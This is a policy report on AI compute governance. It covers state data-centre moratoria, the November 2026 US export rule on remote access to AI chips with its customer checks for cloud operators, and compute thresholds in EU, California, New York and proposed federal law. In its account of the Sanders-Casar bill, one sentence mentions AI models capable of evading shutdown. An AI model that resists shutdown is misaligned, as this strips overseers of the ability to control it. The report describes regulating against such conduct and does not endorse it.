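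According to the Rockland County Business Journal's *Governor Hochul Signs Executive Order Imposing One-Year Moratorium on Large Data Centers* (2026), the order covers data centres that provide storage, cloud computing or content delivery to third parties, and exempts those designed for research. A company that trains models in its own data centre, the kind of site a rule written for AI safety would cover first, might argue that the order doesn't apply because the site serves no third parties and is designed for research.

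The state legislature had passed a stricter bill in June, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly. It would apply to data centres of 20 MW or more and require them to produce their own energy, some of it renewable. WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026) reports that Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, preferred the governor's order. Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed the bill by 23 November, and she has until the end of the year to decide.

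Other states have moved more slowly. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in April, but the governor vetoed it. In Illinois, a 638-page bill on data centres' energy and water use failed in the spring, and talks broke down again in the autumn, according to CBS News' *Data center inaction* (2026).

Local voters have been much less hesitant to restrict data centres. On 3 November they decided 41 measures in ten states and favoured new limits or requirements in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Many measures apply only above a certain size, typically 25 MW, or for a short period such as 180 days. State law often protects projects that already have approval. One of the strictest measures, in Kansas, imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

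Electricity prices and local harms explain nearly all of this. In his letter, Abbott named affordable energy, a reliable grid and water, according to Texas Standard. An organiser in Florida told Mother Jones that voters almost always brought up utility bills and data centres (*Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026). New York regulates frontier models separately, and from January their developers must report critical safety incidents to a new state office within 72 hours, according to ABC Color's *Nueva York amplía la regulación para desarrolladores de Inteligencia Artificial* (2026).

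How a moratorium ends depends partly on why it was imposed. A developer that pays for its own power and compensates the neighbours has addressed most of the complaints, regardless of what models it intends to train.

### How much a freeze would slow frontier training

A freeze on construction limits total capacity but lets owners decide how to use what they have. The largest existing sites already have far more power than the example run needs, and developers such as OpenAI use most of their compute for other things. A developer short of chips could therefore still train its next model by postponing experiments or serving fewer customers, and ordinary users would probably feel the shortage first.

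A long national freeze would still slow frontier development, because developers have relied on ever larger sites. The record for electrical power at one site has been doubling about every ten months. At that rate, a one-year freeze would prevent about 2.3-fold growth (2^(12/10)). Owners could make up some of the lost computing power by replacing old chips with more efficient ones. The Sanders bill might prevent that because it bans upgrades, but the measures in New York and Texas apparently would not.

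State and local measures have much less effect. Higgins's *In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions* quotes Sid Jha, who runs a climate-risk company, as saying that "data centers will just move to the states with more favorable regulations." Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 GW, while the industry expected 38 GW to come online by 2027. The delayed capacity is small by comparison, although the figures cannot include projects that developers never proposed, and the November votes are too recent to have had much effect.

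Developers can also build sites that fall below size limits. A site just below New York's 50 MW threshold could complete the example run in a little over 14 months. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are already looking for sites of 20 to 30 MW because their largest projects face delays. Such sites are slow for training on their own but useful for inference, and using them for inference would free larger sites for training.

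Some local remedies could make oversight of AI harder. Hochul wants data centres to "bring their own power" or pay more for electricity, and Texas exempts sites that stay off the grid. Both policies protect households from higher bills but encourage developers to build private power stations. If a site has no grid connection, no utility can audit it or cut its supply.

### Bargaining power, costs and China

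Supporters can reply that a pause gives a government time to write rules and leverage to negotiate them. Texas shows that this can work, since within about three and a half months ERCOT had gathered information on community impacts that developers had previously had little reason to supply. Hochul's administration suggests giving host communities $1 million in benefits per megawatt. The hardware in xAI's Colossus cost about $23 million per megawatt, so the payment would add only around 4% to that cost. Governments could probably ask for a good deal more, including security measures, before developers gave up on a site, but so far they have asked for money, power and water.

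Opponents say a moratorium sends jobs and investment elsewhere. Digital Realty, a data centre operator, told Reuters that New York's moratorium would push investment out of the state (*New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium*, 2026). Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned that companies might build overseas. A moratorium also benefits companies that already have capacity. According to National Law Review, existing sites are likely to face less competition and may charge higher rents, which would hurt small AI developers more than companies that own their data centres.

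The objection about China applies mainly to a national freeze. Trump has argued that the United States can supervise AI under existing laws without slowing down and losing its lead. If American compute stopped growing and China's grew as fast as world chip sales have recently, China would catch up in about 2.2 years. It would probably take longer, because Huawei's expected output for 2026 is less than half the compute China already had at the end of 2025. But the best Chinese models are only months behind, so American developers could lose their lead in models well before their lead in hardware.

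The sponsors' answer is the export clause, which would put pressure on other countries to pass similar laws and would stop American companies from moving their chips abroad. The pressure would be strongest on American allies, which depend on Nvidia, and much weaker on China, whose government has already discouraged its companies from buying American chips. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have said they would support slowing down if others did too.

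## Data centre operators and the duty to know who rents their chips

Moratoria and zoning rules apply to whoever builds a data centre, but the company that trains a model there is often a tenant. A tenant needs no building permit and, until recently, needed no export licence. The operator bills the tenant, so it usually knows more about the tenant than any government does. Researchers and officials have therefore proposed requiring operators, as banks already are, to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is and who owns or controls it. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has in effect required such checks at data centres outside the United States, mainly to find Chinese customers.

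### Why renting escaped the export rules

Export law governs the movement of goods, software and technical knowledge. A developer in Shanghai who rents chips in Malaysia sends a program and data over a network and gets a trained model back, while the chips stay in Malaysia. BIS used to accept that its rules did not cover this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes its earlier guidance that a provider of computing capacity is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

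In 2023 BIS restricted AI chip sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, but a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could still buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese developer. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the top ten importers of AI chips, well above where the size of their economies would suggest. Smugglers probably took some of those chips to China, but renting had the advantage of appearing legal.

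### What a provider knows about its customers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) assigns compute providers four roles in AI oversight. A provider secures its customers' models and data, which matters because stealing a model's weights gets around controls on hardware. It keeps records of who uses large amounts of compute, so that a regulator can consult them. It verifies what customers tell the regulator, for instance by comparing the reported size of a training run with the chips the customer rented. It also enforces the rules by refusing or cutting off customers who break them.

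Record keeping is the cheapest of these because a provider needs most of the records for billing. They contain the customer's name, address and means of payment, the type and number of chips, and the hours of use. These figures set a ceiling on the size of a training run. The 145-day example uses 100,000 chips for 3,480 hours each, or 348 million chip-hours:

348 million x 3,600 seconds x 10^15 = 1.25 x 10^27 operations

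The run uses only 5 x 10^26 operations because the chips achieve 40% of their rated speed. Even without knowing the utilisation, the provider can tell that this customer could be developing a frontier model and that a customer with a thousandth of the chip-hours could not.

A bill shows much less about what the chips are used for, because a customer pays the same whether a chip is training a model, running one to answer questions or standing idle. Inferring the kind of job from signals such as power draw requires a separate technique called workload classification, which is less certain. A bill also doesn't show who benefits from the work. The customer may be a reseller or a company that someone else controls, and the provider will learn this only by asking for ownership documents and checking them.

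Verification also creates a conflict of interest. Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent chips to AI developers and develop their own models, so a duty to examine customers' work would give them information about their rivals. A provider can stop a training run within minutes, which makes enforcement powerful but also means that a mistaken decision could do a lot of damage to an honest customer.

### Two earlier attempts

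In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of all foreign customers. The rule would also have made them report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyber attacks, a requirement from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI. It was still a proposal when Biden left office a year later.

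BIS tried to reward operators for openness. Under its data-centre version of the Validated End-User programme, an operator that BIS had vetted in advance could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Applicants had to disclose information including their current and potential customers, any dealings with companies under US sanctions or export restrictions, and their plans for physical and information security (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). These requirements covered two of the roles in *Governing Through the Cloud*, securing and record keeping, and operators had a commercial reason to accept both.

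BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, built a worldwide system around such approvals in January 2025. It sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, countries under US arms embargoes remained largely shut out, and most other countries could buy only limited quantities. An operator from the United States or a close ally could seek a "universal" approval to build in many countries, and other operators could seek a "national" one for a single country. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), exporters had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, and approved operators would have had to meet baseline security requirements from January 2026.

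Two days before that first date, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) notes that BIS had still not removed the rule's text from its regulations by mid-2026. The United States went eighteen months without the old system or a replacement.

The November 2026 rule formally repealed the tiers, the control on model weights and the data-centre approval programme. It also ended the programme's inventory and reporting requirements, which would have been useful for the location checks that Congress is considering. The new rule puts more pressure on operators to identify their customers, but it offers them no trusted status in return and, according to published accounts, sets no security standard.

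### The trigger in the November 2026 rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on the day it was published, requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, remote access to a "significant volume" of computing power to or for a restricted company. A company is restricted if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists China (including Hong Kong), Iran, Iraq, Belarus and Cambodia among the embargoed countries.

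A significant volume is more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the processing scores that BIS uses to classify chips. An H100 scores about 15,800:

12,000,000 / 15,800 = 759, or roughly 750 H100s

Nvidia's newer B200 scores 36,000, so 333 of them reach the limit, and they fit into five cabinets. At xAI's prices for its Colossus cluster, 750 H100s would cost about $26 million and need just over 1 MW with cooling. New York's moratorium on data centres starts at 50 MW, so the cloud rule applies to operations far too small to notice from outside.

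The limit is also far below what frontier training needs. In a year, 750 H100s could do about 10^25 operations, so the example run would take them about 53 years. They are much more useful for running a finished model, which BIS also wants to prevent. If one copy of a frontier model takes a few dozen chips, 750 could run perhaps twenty copies. WilmerHale calls the limit "notably low" and points out that the Diffusion Rule would have let a company buy more than twice that amount as a small order, without a licence.

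The limit applies to the capacity available at one time rather than to total computation, so a customer could run chips for years without exceeding it. It is also unclear whether customers' access is added together. WilmerHale's account suggests that BIS adds up the access of all restricted customers, while National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) refers to access for "a company". A data centre that rents 100 H100s to each of ten Chinese customers would need a licence on the first reading but not on the second.

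Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing one customer's chips among their own buildings, because the limit applies to the combined capacity of "linked data centers". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes these as separate sites connected so that they work as a single pool. A digital connection is enough for sites to count as linked. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies with several sites to assess whether BIS might count them together, and whether to keep the computing power that serves restricted customers separate from the rest.

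### Knowledge and the customer's customers

Most export controls on end use depend on what the exporter knows, which gives it a reason not to ask how its products will be used. BIS has tried to remove that reason by requiring the exporter to obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks, including whether restricted persons directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. According to Holland & Knight, if the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use. National Law Review describes this more mildly, as a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before shipping. On either account, Nvidia or a server maker takes a serious legal risk if it supplies a data centre that keeps its customers secret.

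The words "to or for" extend the check to customers' customers. BIS gives the example of a data centre whose customer is unrestricted but trains or helps to train models for a restricted company, or provides models to it. If a Singaporean start-up trains a model on 1,000 H100s rented in Japan and supplies it to a bank in Shanghai, the data centre's supplier may need a licence even though no Chinese company rented the chips. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators' existing contracts may not entitle them to this information about their customers' customers.

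A licence can become necessary after the chips have arrived. If a data centre starts providing restricted companies with more than the permitted amount, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, and whoever makes the transfer must obtain a licence, even an operator that had no part in importing the chips. An exporter that ships without a licence must warn the recipient about it. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on particular goods by writing to a company, as it did with Nvidia's H20 in 2025.

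Data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to obtain a licence. Those that continue serving these companies without one "face future export restrictions". BIS doesn't identify the existing prohibition that such a licence would lift, as WilmerHale notes, so an operator can't easily tell what offence it would commit by ignoring the deadline. The threat is still real, because AI chips become outdated within a few years and an operator that can't buy new ones will lose its customers to competitors.

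### Recommender systems

The rule exempts computing power that a data centre provides only for "commercial recommender systems". These systems rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, as in an online shop or a video app, and must not generate anything new. BIS reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. Anyone who relies on the exemption must file a report with BIS.

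The exemption spares Chinese shopping and social media companies a good deal of disruption, but compliance is hard to check. Customers must use the chips exclusively for exempt work, and billing records cannot show whether they do. The same chips can recommend videos at one time and train a language model at another, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, does both kinds of work.

Some hypothetical cases show how the main parts of the rule work together. In these cases, no restricted customer uses more than half of its data centre's computing power.

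| Case | Licence needed under the rule? |
|---|---|
| A data centre in Japan rents 500 H100s to one Chinese developer | No |
| The same data centre rents it 5,000 H100s | Yes |
| A Chinese retailer uses 5,000 H100s in Japan only to rank products | No, but a report to BIS |
| A Malaysian cloud company buys H100s for local customers | Yes, because of the destination |
| An American cloud company buys H100s for its site in Malaysia and has no restricted customers | No, but monthly reports |
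| A data centre in Texas rents 5,000 H100s to a Chinese developer | Apparently not |

The export rule covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it does not apply to a chip that stays in Texas. BIS (2026) accordingly describes the rule in its press release as a measure against remote computing through third countries. The 2024 customer identification proposal would have covered American data centres.

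### Five newly licensed countries and the Emirates

Under a separate requirement, exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whatever the chips will be used for. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS chose these countries because it was concerned that companies there were passing chips on to China and other restricted places. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. BIS will review applications case by case and consider how good a country's export controls are and how well it cooperates on enforcement.

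Buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States need no licence for these countries, but their suppliers must report each month on the quantity and type of chips, their processing power, their destination and the companies involved. American cloud companies can therefore expand in Southeast Asia without waiting for BIS, which gives them an advantage over local ones. The limit on serving restricted companies still applies to American operators. Their advantage may not last, because according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, President Trump has also spoken of restricting American companies' data centres abroad.

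The monthly reports show which American companies receive chips in Malaysia but not who rents them. A host government can find out more easily, because it can compel operators to answer and can send inspectors without asking permission. Malaysia has required a permit for exports and transshipments of American AI chips since July 2025, and it plans disclosure rules of its own. If those rules require operators to name their tenants and the tenants' owners, exporters could check an operator's answers against an official record. Disclosing only chips or power use would help with smuggling but not with remote access. Malaysia has a reason to be thorough, since BIS will consider its cooperation in every licence decision.

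Holland & Knight also reports a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions involving only certain preapproved companies. The rule's summary mentions only the other five countries. In 2023, BIS had already extended its chip controls to countries on the US missile-proliferation list, which then included the Emirates, so the exception may matter more than the requirement.

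### Rules for foundries and chip designers

A company that can neither buy nor rent Nvidia's chips could design its own and have a foreign foundry make them, as Huawei did when it obtained TSMC's wafers through another company. Foundries, and the firms that package and test chips, must therefore presume that certain advanced processors are data-centre chips in the strictest export class unless they have specific grounds to think otherwise. The November rule removes two of the ways to overcome this presumption for designers that are based in, or have an ultimate parent in, the five newly licensed countries or any country on the US national-security, missile or arms-embargo lists.

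Such a designer generally has to be "approved" or "authorised". Approval is decided company by company, while authorisation depends partly on where the company is based. According to Holland & Knight, a designer headquartered outside Taiwan and two groups of US partner countries cannot be authorised. This excludes Israeli designers, who face immediate disruption unless they already have approval. Another provision requires a licence to transfer chips in the most strictly controlled class to any destination if they were made for a designer with neither status. A foundry therefore has to identify who owns its customers, much as a cloud company does.

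### Whether the 2018 law covers a service

BIS takes its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers the export, re-export and in-country transfer of goods, software and technology. WilmerHale doubts that the act supports every part of the rule. BIS's earlier guidance treated computing capacity as a service outside the regulations. BIS had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the 2018 act to access through cloud services, but Congress has not enacted it. Because BIS asked Congress for this power, its claim that it already had the power is open to a legal challenge.

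BIS can reply that it is still regulating chips. It has long controlled exports based on how the recipient will use the goods, and requiring a licence for chips bound for a data centre with large Chinese customers fits that practice. The argument is weaker for chips that were installed years ago. No chips move when an operator signs a new customer, so BIS has to count the change of use as a transfer. The argument is weakest when a data centre keeps serving its existing customers, because the use hasn't changed either.

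The uncertainty may have little practical effect. The 2018 act exempts most BIS decisions from the usual procedures for challenging agencies in court, and few operators would want to sue the department that decides whether they can buy chips. Congress could also settle the question. The AI Overwatch Act, which negotiators accepted for the annual defence bill, has provisions on remote access. A clear statute would be safer for BIS than its present interpretation, which a later administration can reverse as easily as this one reversed an earlier interpretation.

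BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule always covered some rentals, because it applied to chips supplied "for" a Chinese company. In its view, this includes deals in which such a company was the real purchaser or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. On this reading, companies that broke the rule should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such assertions "contestable".

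BIS's guidance of 31 May 2026 makes the agency's position harder to defend. The guidance confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply Chinese-owned companies outside China, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). But Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reports that BIS also told bona fide data centre operators that, until further notice, they need not stop using their chips because of the guidance. An operator that was otherwise following the rules could reasonably have taken this as permission to keep serving a large Chinese tenant.

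The dispute also affects current licensing. Under the new control, BIS reviews applications case by case. The 2023 control has no minimum quantity, and it applies a presumption of denial to Chinese companies outside China. If BIS is right, a Chinese tenant with 60% of a small data centre could face stricter treatment than a tenant with 5,000 chips in a very large one.

### Privacy and cost

Customers have good reasons to keep their computing private. The size of a cluster can reveal a developer's plans, and a list of tenants is valuable to a rival operator. A KYC check needs only the customer's identity, ownership and amount of compute, so the operator does not have to read the customer's data or inspect its model. But under the November rule, some of this information goes to the exporter, a commercial supplier that may have other interests in the market. Nvidia, for example, invests in some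 of the companies that buy its chips. A government register would let suppliers confirm that a data centre had passed its checks without seeing the customers' names.

Foreign privacy law may also prevent an operator from answering. Under the earlier approval programme, an applicant could leave out its customer list if there was a "legal prohibition" on supplying it. Under the new rule, an operator that cannot answer is treated the same as one that refuses. BIS evidently wanted to stop companies from using local law as an excuse, but the rule may also penalise honest operators in countries with strict privacy laws.

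The checks probably cost little relative to what large customers pay. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 750 H100s earn a provider about $13 million a year, and a thorough $50,000 investigation of ownership would take 0.4% of that. The burden is heavier for a provider with thousands of small customers. If BIS adds up the use of all restricted companies, the provider has to know something about every customer. A higher limit, or a clear rule that each customer's use is counted separately, would remove most of this work. A limit of 100 million TPP, about 6,300 H100s, would still be only 6% of the cluster in the example run.

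### Split purchases and private clusters

A customer can also rent from several unrelated providers, each of which sees only its own part. The provision on linked data centres does not solve this, because the providers have no way to learn of one another. The gap is smaller than it seems for frontier training, because a developer would need more than 130 rentals below the limit to assemble 100,000 H100s, and would then have to run one job across them over ordinary connections. It is much larger for inference, since copies of a model can run independently. Only a body that receives reports from many providers could add up a customer's total, and the November rule creates no general register of customers.

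KYC checks don't cover a developer that trains on its own chips. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI train models in their own data centres, so no independent provider keeps records of what they do. Chinese companies also have clusters at home. A cloud rule can keep them from renting more capacity abroad, but it gives the US government no information about how they use those clusters. A government that wants to know what an American developer trains on its own cluster has to require the developer to report it.

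## Compute thresholds and the duties they trigger

A law that requires developers to report their training has to define which models it covers. The European Union, California and New York all use a compute threshold, which is the number of training operations above which a model's developer has extra duties. These duties range from notifying a regulator to publishing a safety plan, and a bill in the US Congress would require a licence. Regulators can apply the threshold before a model is trained, because developers know roughly how much compute they will use. But compute is only an indirect measure of how dangerous a model is, and developers calculate the figure themselves.

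### Two ways to count

A developer can count operations from the design of the model or from the time its chips spend on training. The first method is the rule of thumb already used for the hypothetical trillion-parameter model, with word fragments called tokens:

compute = 6 x parameters x tokens

About two of the six operations go into predicting the next token, and the other four into working out how to correct the parameters.

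The second method rearranges the formula for the duration of a run:

compute = chips x seconds x peak operations per second x utilisation

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using 5,000 H100s for 53 days (4.58 million seconds) at 40% utilisation.

From the model: 6 x 10^11 x 1.5 x 10^13 = 9.0 x 10^24

From the chips: 5,000 x 4.58 x 10^6 x 10^15 x 0.4 = 9.2 x 10^24

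The two results agree because the developer knows its utilisation. An outsider who assumed 50% would calculate 1.1 x 10^25 from the same chips, which is above the EU's main threshold of 10^25.

The first formula fits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters belong in the formula. Text counts each time the model trains on it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include the example of an anonymous model that trained on 61 billion tokens of text 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion tokens.

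Developers may use either method, and the European Commission (2025) asks only that their estimate be accurate to within 30%. The developer in the example could therefore report 9 x 10^24 in good faith when the true figure was as high as 1.17 x 10^25. Unlike the export controls, the guidelines do not adjust for the bit length of the numbers, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers trains faster but does not reduce its count.

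### What goes into the total

After the main training run, called pre-training, developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Much of the text for these stages is synthetic data, written by a model.

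Under the EU guidelines, developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and anything else that changes the parameters. California's threshold also covers fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

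The EU also counts private synthetic data that the developer generated and threw away. Suppose the developer in the example has its model write 10 trillion tokens, then fine-tunes it on the best trillion. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, since there is nothing to correct:

- pre-training: 9.0 x 10^24
- writing 10 trillion tokens: 2 x 10^11 x 10^13 = 2.0 x 10^24
- fine-tuning on one trillion: 6 x 10^11 x 10^12 = 0.6 x 10^24

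The total is 1.16 x 10^25, so the model is now above the threshold. If the developer had to count only the tokens it kept, the total would be 9.8 x 10^24 and the model would stay below it.

Developers do not have to count toward a threshold the compute used for safety tests, failed experiments, generating synthetic data that anyone can download, or training auxiliary models, such as those that score attempts in reinforcement learning. They can also leave out the compute used to train a larger model whose answers they use to teach a smaller one. This last exclusion is a weakness because the smaller model can acquire abilities that its own compute figure does not reflect.

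The European Commission treats everything a company does to its model after pre-training begins as work on the same model, so later updates can push it over the threshold. A different company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. For a model trained with 5 x 10^26 operations, that is about 1.7 x 10^26. According to the California State Assembly, California's SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied to anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with 3 x 10^25 operations, which is less than a fifth as much.

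### The thresholds compared

The strictest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Democratic Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced in September 2026. The other thresholds below come from laws already passed or from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023.

| Measure | Threshold | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
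|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 (indicative) | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | In force since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10^25 | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | In force since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or a cluster above 10^20 operations per second with fast networking | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
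| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Published safety framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | In force from January 2027 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10^25 | Pause, then a charter and approval before deployment | In committee |

Illinois's SB 315 is another state measure aimed at frontier developers.

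The EU's lower threshold is only a guide to whether a model is general-purpose. A model that can only forecast the weather is not general-purpose, even if its developer used 10^24 operations to train it.

Executive Order 14110 was the only one of these measures to set a threshold for hardware as well as for models. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), it covered clusters with more than 10^20 operations per second and networking above 100 gigabits per second. One hundred thousand H100s at 16 bits reach 10^20 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would pass the order's threshold for models in 29 days. A hardware threshold lets a government know who could train a covered model, even if nobody has started.

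The EU's main threshold covers many more models than the American ones. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations by June 2025, and the number has grown since. No model was known to have passed 10^26 when Biden signed his order. The largest models of the leading American developers probably exceed it now, but most of these companies keep their training compute secret, so there is no reliable count. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training used 5 × 10^26 operations.

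Fixed thresholds cover more models each year as developers buy more chips. At 40% utilisation, Meta's Prometheus site would reach 10^25 operations in about nine hours and 10^26 in less than four days. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 and review it periodically. The same paper gives a doubling time of about six months for frontier training compute, so a tenfold increase would offset only about 20 months of growth. The European Commission can change the threshold without a new act of the European Parliament, but the law has no formula for doing so.

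### From notification to licence

Notification is the lightest of these obligations. In the EU, a developer has to estimate its compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations, the developer must report it to the European Commission within two weeks and explain how it was calculated. Training can go ahead in the meantime.

Passing the threshold creates only a presumption that the model is among the most capable. A developer can try to rebut this, for instance with benchmark results, but its duties apply while the Commission considers the case. The developer cannot argue that its safeguards make a highly capable model harmless, because the law requires those safeguards anyway. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

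Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by simulated attacks, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models and the hardware they run on (European Commission). The Commission can demand information, run its own evaluations and have a model withdrawn from the market. Since August 2026 it can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that released models before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

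California relies more on public disclosure. SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish reports on their models and protects employees who raise concerns, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. ZwillGen says large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, update it every year and send the state their risk assessments. BillTrack50 describes large developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million. The state doesn't approve the framework or the model.

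The federal government has had no compulsory threshold since January 2025. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that lets developers voluntarily share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Several proposals in Congress would go further. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the previous Congress, would have created an AI safety review office in the Commerce Department. A summary from the Office of Sen. Blackburn, a Republican, describes an Energy Department programme that would evaluate advanced systems and collect data on the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control.

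The Sanders-Casar bill would immediately halt work on advanced AI systems, which its summary defines as those trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

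The department would decide what an application had to contain. But the published descriptions of the bill indicate what an applicant would have to accept:

- It would have to disclose its plans before training, because it would need authorisation to develop a model as well as to distribute it.
- The department would monitor the model for dangerous capabilities at every stage, which would require access to unfinished versions.
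- The company would have to remove capabilities such as evading shutdown or carrying out unauthorised cyber attacks, under the department's supervision.
- The finished model would need a separate approval before deployment.

Even after approval, the department could order a company to modify a dangerous system, disconnect it from the internet or make it inoperable, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. A company that broke the rules could lose its authorisation and forfeit assets, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years.

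*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) would permanently ban superintelligence itself, regardless of compute. It defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read literally, this definition might cover some models already on sale. It is also much harder to apply in advance than a compute threshold, since nobody can measure a model's performance until it exists. The threshold is therefore needed to stop developers before they build a model that might meet the definition.

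Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the bill, but it is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Like the data centre moratorium, it will lapse in January 2027 unless its sponsors reintroduce it.

### Does compute track risk?

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the main case for thresholds in their 2024 paper *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue that training compute correlates with capability, costs little to measure, and is known before training begins. Outsiders can also check it, at least in principle. No other measure combines these advantages. Benchmark scores are closer to what regulators care about, but they come too late to influence training, and developers can tune a model to do well on particular tests.

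Heim and Koessler want to use compute only as a first filter. It would identify the models that warrant notification and evaluation, and the evaluation results would determine which safeguards the developer needs.

Sara Hooker, then head of research at the non-profit lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that existing thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk. She wrote that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Better data and training methods let developers do more with less compute. A trained model can also become more capable if it is given more time to compute before answering, and none of the thresholds counts this additional compute.

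Regulators accept part of this criticism. The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy", according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he argued that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold but lighter duties. That law states that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future and require further legislation (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025).

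Hooker's objection matters more the heavier the duty is, so the two sides disagree less than it appears. If a harmless model passes the EU threshold, its developer has to file a notification and can argue for an exemption, whereas under the Sanders-Casar bill the developer would have to stop work indefinitely. Compute is accurate enough for deciding who should file a notification, but it is a poor basis for deciding whose work to ban. A licensing system could reduce the problem by setting a higher threshold than the one for notification, but the bill uses the same threshold as the EU.

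Any compute threshold can miss dangerous models that fall below it. A lower threshold for particular fields would help, and Executive Order 14110 set one of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The EU's power to designate individual models is more flexible, but the Commission has to learn about a model before using it.

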